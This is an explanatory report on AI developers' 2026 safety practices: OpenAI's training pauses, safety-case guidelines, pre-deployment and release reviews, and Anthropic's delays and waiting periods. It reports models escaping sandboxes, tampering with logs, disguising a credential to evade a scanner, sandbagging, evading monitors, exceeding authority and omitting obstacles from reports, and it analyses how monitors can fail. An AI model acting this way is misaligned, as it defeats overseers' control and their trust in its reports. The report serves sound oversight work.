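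A rule like this works only if most alerts are worth answering. Suppose a run produces a million transcripts a day, of which 10 show dangerous behaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore its alerts. If a second, more careful check removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would have about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones to review each day. This is why developers use compute-intensive investigators to check what lightweight detectors flag, and why monitoring takes so much computing power.

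OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running the models) that it monitored. The effect on the company's total spending depends on how much inference it monitors. For example, monitoring half of all inference would add about 10% to its inference costs.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some work as soon as it discovered the break-in. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused any frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were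 "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also responding to signs that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities.

Work resumed one workload at a time. Each had to meet stricter requirements for isolating code written by a model and for preventing a single breach from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced employees' and systems' standing access. It required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools when the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first.

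For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training. The run was still on hold on August 26. It restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. In its August announcements, OpenAI described the kind of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run met a fixed standard or managers decided they had waited long enough.

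The new controls failed once soon afterward. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that an agent had slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In June, staff had allowed agents that did far more than this to continue, so OpenAI had at least become quicker to stop work over a small breach. By November it was training frontier models with no live internet access and had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out so engineers could find the remaining gaps.

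Monitoring used computing power, and the pauses took up engineers' time and delayed research. OpenAI described the burden as great but published no total. It also worried about falling behind competitors and, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry.

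The first of these standards would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, and OpenAI proposed perplexity as one measure of when it should apply. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Engineers can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before the model uses any tools, so it could be an early sign of a more capable model. On its own it would be a crude trigger, because the figure depends on the text chosen and on how each company's software divides it into fragments, and a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous.

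### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases on September 28, during the second pause. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail.

People and AI agents should search the training tasks for ways to cheat, fix the tasks that allow it, and adjust the graders to penalise hacking the environment. The developer should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test can look safer than it is. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI suggests setting limits in advance for this kind of awareness and blocking a run that exceeds them.

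To test containment, engineers should repeatedly use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach. These tests are risky, so they need their own safety analysis. Developers should also store transcripts in a form nobody can alter, because agents tampered with their records in July. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert by the deadline, the run should pause automatically.

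OpenAI's operating rules are meant to make objections harder to ignore. After a team writes its safety case, a different staff member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and presents the results in a dissent report. The team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Under such a system, the employees who complained about missing monitors could have put their objection in a report that the training team had to answer.

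A majority cannot overrule one worried reviewer's veto, but everyone who holds the veto is a company executive, who could lose a good deal of influence with colleagues by using it. OpenAI tries to counter this pressure by making leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. It would also give internal oversight bodies access to the case and auditors enough access to check it. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the case.

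After a serious incident, investigators should run experiments to find the cause. They might retrain a model without a suspected cause to see whether the bad behaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs. The company should update staff regularly, let them request the raw transcripts, warn affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish the findings when the investigation ends.

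IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a developer should be able to trace everywhere it has used a misaligned model. Such a model may already have written training data for its successor or graded that successor's work, so isolating the model would not remove its influence.

thezvi, a frequent critic of the AI companies, did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

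### A small safety case

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them during AI development as well as deployment.

A safety case for training might start with the narrow claim that a model in reinforcement learning will not harm any computer outside its training cluster over the next 14 days. The table shows a simplified safety case with invented figures.

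| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave its sandbox | The latest checkpoint made 500 serious attempts to escape, and all failed | The model may become a better hacker during the 14 days |
| If it does leave, monitors will detect it and staff will stop it in time | Monitors caught 198 of 200 staged escapes, and staff stopped each of those within 30 minutes | A real escape may look unlike the staged ones |
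| It will rarely try | It attempted to escape in 1 of 2,000 decoy tasks | It may have recognised the decoys |

The risk of an undetected escape depends on whether the sandbox and the monitors tend to fail together. After 500 failed escape attempts, a true escape rate of up to about 0.6% is still plausible, and the monitors missed 1% of staged escapes. If the two kinds of failure were independent, at most about 0.006% of attempts would lead to an undetected escape. But a model capable of leaving the sandbox might also be good at avoiding the monitors. If they missed half of the real escapes, that upper limit would rise to 0.3%. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of both safeguards together, in which a model tries to escape without being noticed.

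The reviewer also has to confirm that the safeguards in the argument are switched on. Even a good monitor would not have helped in July, because OpenAI was not running it on the tests that went wrong. Because this case is valid for only 14 days, the team would have to repeat the tests on a newer checkpoint before going further.

This short shelf life helps to explain why OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A training run is meant to change the model, so evidence about last week's checkpoint may not apply to this week's. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can test a part until it breaks and expect the next part of the same design to behave similarly. OpenAI itself cites the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. Before May, for instance, a safety case could easily have covered one agent escaping alone and overlooked hundreds of supposedly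 isolated agents working together. Reviewers can add each new danger to the next case, but they have no established failure rates for dangers nobody has seen.

### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin pretraining its next model until January. It had planned to begin in November, so the delay would last six weeks or more. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives better security and alignment as the reasons. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

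According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), dozens of Anthropic's technical employees, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, had already switched to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. Smaller-scale research continued, and the company planned to try a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

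OpenAI's pauses came after models had escaped their limits. Anthropic acted before pretraining, so it could better protect the weights before there were new ones to steal, and correct the data before a model learned from it. But it had no new model to examine, so it could not know whether it was fixing the right problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks acceptable.

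It is hard to establish how far the delay set Anthropic back or slowed AI. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The field as a whole may slow much less, since Anthropic's rivals and its own smaller experiments keep going. The delay could still be worthwhile if it leaves the next model better protected and better aligned.

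A more basic objection is that outsiders cannot verify the delay. A company could announce a postponement when its chips, data or engineers were not ready anyway, and the public could not tell the difference. Anthropic has begun working with embedded assessors, who are in a better position to check. They would need to see the original training schedule, records of how the reserved computing power was used from November onwards, and the written standard that security and alignment must meet before pretraining starts.

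## Reviewing a model before its own developers use it

A new model leaves the sandbox when staff start using it for real work. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model could then leak data or bypass a security restriction while doing a legitimate task for an employee.

A model may also help to build its successor. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code. A model that altered a few numbers or hid an inconvenient result could mislead the researchers relying on it, and they would struggle to notice because nobody knows in advance how an experiment should turn out. It might do this just because it was trying too hard to finish its task, without any malice.

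Outsiders can test a released model and complain about it, but they usually don't know that an internal model exists. Laws also place few requirements on internal use, so the company's own review may be the only one until it chooses to tell someone about the model.

### The steps of the review

A review before staff use a model has four parts: alignment tests the model must pass, limits on what it can access, a small first group of users, and a rule for withdrawing it.

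Staff should get access only after the model passes the tests, and reviewers should write down the pass mark before they see the results. The test tasks should resemble the work staff will give the model, including how long it takes. Access can then start with limited permissions. A model that suggests changes to code can do less damage than one that runs them, so each new permission should require a separate decision.

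Releasing a model to a small group of employees first limits the damage from problems the tests missed. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing this. If 50 employees each give the model 20 tasks a day, the chance of seeing the problem at least once reaches about 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. Giving the model to 5,000 employees would reveal the problem much faster, but would also cause about ten serious failures on the first day. These figures assume that someone notices each failure, so the first users need close monitoring.

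The withdrawal rule should state who can remove the model, what evidence is enough to remove it, and what must change before it returns. The developer also needs a working mechanism for shutting the model off. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff use needs a similar mechanism, because an agent may keep working long after the employee who started it has gone home.

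### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that this persistence led the model, during limited and monitored internal use, to behave in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught.

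This model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, when it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report only on Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions and posted its results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up at the same point. Their failure to escape was partly due to a lack of persistence and skill, so it was weak evidence that they were well aligned.

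OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Information a model has published stays out after the model is withdrawn, and the next leak could reveal something more sensitive than a training technique.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, writing openly that it did so to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls judged each action separately, and each could look acceptable by itself.

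OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
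- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

Better memory may prevent some failures, but it would not have prevented the credential failure, because the model knew it was getting around a control. The monitor is more relevant there, but it lets the user decide whether a paused session should continue. The user wants the task finished and may not understand the security risk, so a reviewer should check that someone else also sees the alert.

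Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop in its own environment, but the command timed out. A reviewer should grade such an action by what would have happened if it had worked.

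The replay is useful but limited evidence. OpenAI published no detection rate, and it acknowledged that a replayed model will not always attempt the same bad action again. The sessions also contained only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. After several weeks of restored but limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the company for taking the model offline and describing the failures candidly. An OpenAI employee, roon, had pointed out that the pause slowed the company's own research. But thezvi objected to OpenAI treating repeated escape attempts as something to monitor and patch. If a model finds several surprising ways out of its sandbox, a smarter one will probably find more, even after engineers close the first ones. On this view, a company should use such failures to find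 out why the model tries to get around its limits, and treat monitoring only as a backup.

That objection is persuasive about future models, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong to restore limited access to this one. A stronger complaint is that OpenAI was slow to disclose the GitHub incident, which it revealed at least ten weeks later, according to Transformer. In the meantime, it had celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

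### The check on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a stricter process by the time it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations", then an initial period of restricted use before Astra models became more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI's monitoring paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints and restricted access to them.

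Some work with Astra was already under way when OpenAI introduced these rules, so the check came before broad staff use of the model but not before all internal use.

OpenAI's account of internal deployment does not list the tests Astra had to pass or the scores it needed, but the alignment results OpenAI published around the release show what such an evaluation can measure. One test began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked an action the model tried to take during office work. The model could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured setting to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. The long-running model had failed in a similar situation, when the scanner blocked it.

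OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence because the tasks came from real work, but a lower rate does not guarantee fewer incidents. If staff gave Astra twice as many tasks as they had given GPT-5.6 Sol, they could expect about the same number of flags.

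Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised reading the results alongside evidence that the model could recognise tests. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These experiments show what Astra can do under instruction, not what it tends to do by itself. They still matter to a reviewer because monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, and a model able to deceive both would make both less reliable.

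### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic had introduced a comparable check several months earlier. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on assessing alignment before internal deployment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the check as a new 24-hour review before staff could use the model more widely as an agent. In *Section 1*, an online summary of the card calls the review a first for Anthropic and says the model became available internally on February 24.

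The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* has the most detailed description of such a review. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about 12 quick assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model would help steal its own weights and whether it was hiding dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents.

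In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the same model privately considered that it might be in a test. Replaying real requests helps with this problem because ordinary requests from staff should look less artificial than tasks that researchers invented.

Problems continued after the review. In a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reported that the model was unusually reliable in testing and early internal use but on rare occasions took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. According to the wiki page, someone once asked it to end one evaluation and it shut down all of them, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved.

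A 24-hour review is too short to show how a model behaves on tasks that take days. Running tests in parallel lets a team examine more tasks, but not longer ones. OpenAI's experience suggests that some of the worst behaviour appears only when a model keeps trying for a long time. It is reasonable to let a small group start using a model after a 24-hour review, but not to give every employee an agent that works for days.

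### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Along with the delay to pretraining, Amodei announced a waiting period on November 30. Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to develop future ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Anthropic had also postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches costly.

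The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. It applies regardless of a model's test results. The tests are still needed because staff may use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work from the first day, so it could have access to sensitive systems throughout the wait.

The exemption makes sense, since safety researchers need to study the new model and could benefit from its help. But much of their work also makes models more capable. For example, OpenAI's memory training kept the long-running model within its instructions for longer, which made it safer, but a model that retains its instructions is also better at long research projects. Repairing a training task that rewards cheating can also improve both safety and capability.

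Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. The critic also quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic could address much of this by recording the purpose of every job that uses the new model during the wait and letting an embedded assessor inspect a sample. The assessor would also need to know when training ended and why Anthropic judged that a model did or did not advance the frontier, because those two decisions determine when the wait starts and whether it applies.

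### The argument for 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes his argument at length. AI companies have used models for years to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters data, and Amodei sees little danger in that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

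Drawing a line between these extremes is difficult. A waiting period removes the need to measure how much of the research AI has done, but someone must still decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last. A legal requirement would also bind a company's American rivals, so the company would lose less by waiting. The proposal came soon after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

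A 60-day wait sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. In 60 days with the old model, researchers would do work that takes 40 days with the new one, so they would lose 20 days. They would lose another 20 days with each later generation, for a total of 120 days over six generations. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days per generation, so the loss grows with the speedup each new model provides.

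Lifland estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
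|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two analyses agree fairly well, but they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which is generous. A company could weaken a real rule by making many small upgrades and arguing that none was significant.

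Even on these assumptions, the wait would add only months. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

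Tech Trenches raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic could more easily afford a wait and the other proposed requirements than a smaller company trying to catch up could. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small developers but not a new competitor that gets close. But that competitor's models would be about as dangerous as Anthropic's, so its size is a better reason to help it with the cost than to exempt it.

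## Deciding whether to release a model

Release gives millions of people outside the company access to a model, and some of them will try to misuse it. Reviewers know more at this stage than at any earlier one, because they have the finished model, its test results and a record of how it behaved with staff. They are also under the most pressure, because customers and the company's sales teams are waiting for the product.

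### The order of a release review

A release review has six steps, and each relies on the one before it.

1. Freeze the version. The team fixes the model's weights, its standing instructions, its tools and the filters around it, and gives the whole package an identifier. Otherwise nobody can be sure that the test results describe the product customers will get.
2. Test the model. Testers measure its dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, then its alignment. They compare every result with the previous model's, because a better average can hide a decline in one area.
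3. Test the safeguards. People inside and outside the company attack the complete product, including its refusals, filters and account checks. If engineers change anything in response, the team freezes a new version and repeats every test that the change could affect.
4. Record disagreements. Each reviewer writes down a conclusion before the decision meeting, with any objection and the evidence that would answer it.
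5. Decide. A named person approves, limits, delays or refuses the release, and gives reasons that answer the objections. At OpenAI a board committee may also delay a launch, according to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*.
6. Publish the evidence. The system card comes out on the day of release, with a log of any later corrections.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026 illustrates several of these steps. In early tests, the model was easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules) than GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the model's refusals before release and accepted that this made it less useful than its predecessor for legitimate security work.

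The testers also disagreed about biology. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own tests for the High level showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI included both results in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so readers could see that the question was open. It published the card on release day with a change log, which is useful because companies do revise these documents. thezvi noticed that OpenAI had softened its wording about AI self-improvement within hours of the launch.

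### What a clean set of tests can show

Reviewers often have to interpret a test with no failures. They can use a simple calculation to find the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one run. It passes a single run with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

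(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that still allows almost 1,000 failures a day. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular model is below the limit. If the true failure rate were above one in 1,000, fewer than 5% of test series this long would come out clean.

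Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on what a failure does. A company might tolerate that many badly formatted spreadsheets but not that many deleted databases. To show that the model fails less than once a day, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. If each run took an hour and the company could do 10,000 at once, the test would take 12.5 days. For the worst harms, even one failure may be too many, and no practical number of runs can rule it out, so the company has to rely on safeguards that work even when the model fails.

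A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. After fixing the fault, the team would need new tasks to find out whether the fix works elsewhere. A clean result from repeating the same runs would mostly show that the fix works on those tasks, because engineers have now fitted the model to them.

The calculation also depends on several conditions that real tests often break.

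| Condition | How it can fail | What 3,000 clean runs then support |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are independent | Testers run 100 tasks 30 times each, and a model that passes a task once nearly always passes it again | Little more than 100 runs would, so a limit of about 3% |
| Graders notice every failure | An automated grader misses half of them | A limit of 1 in 500, or 2,000 failures a day |
| The tasks resemble real use | Attackers look for the requests most likely to work, then share them | No limit on failures under attack |
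| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | It recognises the test and behaves better, or hides an ability | No limit on failures in use |
| The version stays the same | Engineers change the model or its tools after testing | A limit for the old version only |

The fourth condition has become the hardest to check because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. thezvi also suspects sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra, which did oddly poorly in some biology tests and showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

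These are suspicions, and a model can also do badly because it lacks the ability. Repeating the test cannot show why it did badly, since a model that recognises the test will recognise it every time. Replaying real work also helps here, as does looking for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

### When the launch comes first

Testing comes near the end of the schedule, so if managers set the launch date first, every earlier delay leaves less time for testing. Suppose a company leaves eight weeks between the end of training and the launch, and a thorough review takes four. If training runs three weeks late, the review still fits. But if testers find a serious fault in the last week of the review, engineers have only one week to find the cause, fix it and test again. They will probably add a filter instead, because that is quicker than fixing the cause.

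The slowest tests, such as tasks that last for days and studies by outside experts, are the easiest to drop. A public release date also shifts the burden of proof from the product team, which would otherwise have to show that the model is ready, to the reviewers, who must now show that it is dangerous enough to justify an embarrassing delay.

A company needs a launch date, at least so that outside testers can reserve time. It can avoid much of the trouble with a fixed date by promising a minimum testing period that starts when the version is frozen, so that a delay in the freeze also delays the launch.

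#### The GPT-4 test in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to review frontier models before their first release, and had used these processes for GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and before the board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

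When the New York Times asked Microsoft about the test in June 2024, the company first denied that it had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had run small trials that included results from an early version of the model. It said that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

The test also became part of the dispute over Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reported a claim that Altman had not shared information about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

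On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained about a misbehaving Bing chatbot called "Sidney", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. After Microsoft announced the chatbot the following February, many people reported similar behaviour in long conversations. The complaint may not have concerned GPT-4 itself, but it shows that a company learns from a public trial only if someone reads the feedback.

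Later approval could not correct the omission, because users had already been exposed. The board also had no practical way to stop the test, since Microsoft had the model and controlled the search engine. A stronger arrangement would be to withhold the credentials needed to run a model in a public product until the board has recorded its approval.

#### GPT-4o, 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the date in advance and that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. The team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risk. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

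OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although it recognised that the launch had been stressful. It said it had tested the model extensively and initially held back some audio and video features to continue safety work. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been tight and that the company was rethinking its approach.

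No catastrophic ability that the team missed that week has since come to light. The stronger criticism is that the review had little chance of changing the outcome, because OpenAI had already sent out the party invitations and would have found it hard to cancel the release. Outsiders also had to wait almost three months after the release for the evidence, which OpenAI published in the system card on August 8.

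#### Shorter tests and late system cards, 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they had previously had several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

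Automation is a reasonable answer for question sets, which computers can run overnight, but a weaker one for the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, because people need time to work out what to try. A company can support its claim about checkpoints by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version and publishing both sets of results.

Safety documentation has also come out after a model's release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But within days it had opened that version to free users, who faced the same risks whether or not the release was called experimental.

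OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been true, but it let the company decide when it owed the public an explanation. A short note comparing the model with one already on sale would have addressed most of the concern and taken little work.

The same month, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the accusations that OpenAI was lowering its standards to growing competition. That pressure has not eased. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

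### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved after alignment tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often exceeded its authority by continuing without permission or using outside tools that might be unsafe.

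It had improved in other respects: it was better at finishing hard tasks without help and less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up at obstacles. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Training that rewards a model for persisting can also teach it to bypass restrictions, roughly as OpenAI's long-running model had done a few months before. An overall score might have hidden the problem, because the gains could have outweighed the losses.

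The day before its annual developer conference, where it had often launched new products, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. A launch would have been especially valuable then, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review could stop a release. The decision covered only that model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model of the same generation, went on sale.

OpenAI published neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor the scores it needed, so it is harder to tell how bad the results were. The standard is also difficult to infer from other releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than its predecessor to go beyond the user's intent, but OpenAI released it in the summer of 2026. OpenAI may simply have become stricter, since it raised its alignment thresholds after the break-in at Hugging Face.

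GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, poses a similar puzzle. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long work with tools, which suggests that the problem of scope had lessened. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This resembles the dishonesty that was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI disclosed the problem and said it was still investigating the cause, according to Infobae.

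There may be a good explanation, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions being rarer or less serious. Readers could check this if OpenAI published the shelved model's results alongside those of the two it released. Companies have little reason to publish a card for a product they will never sell, but a model that fails review is the best evidence of the standard a model must meet to be released.

### Claude Mythos Preview, held back for its hacking ability

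Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's capabilities. According to Anthropic, it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. Anyone with unrestricted access could have used the model to look for more and attacked before the makers fixed them.

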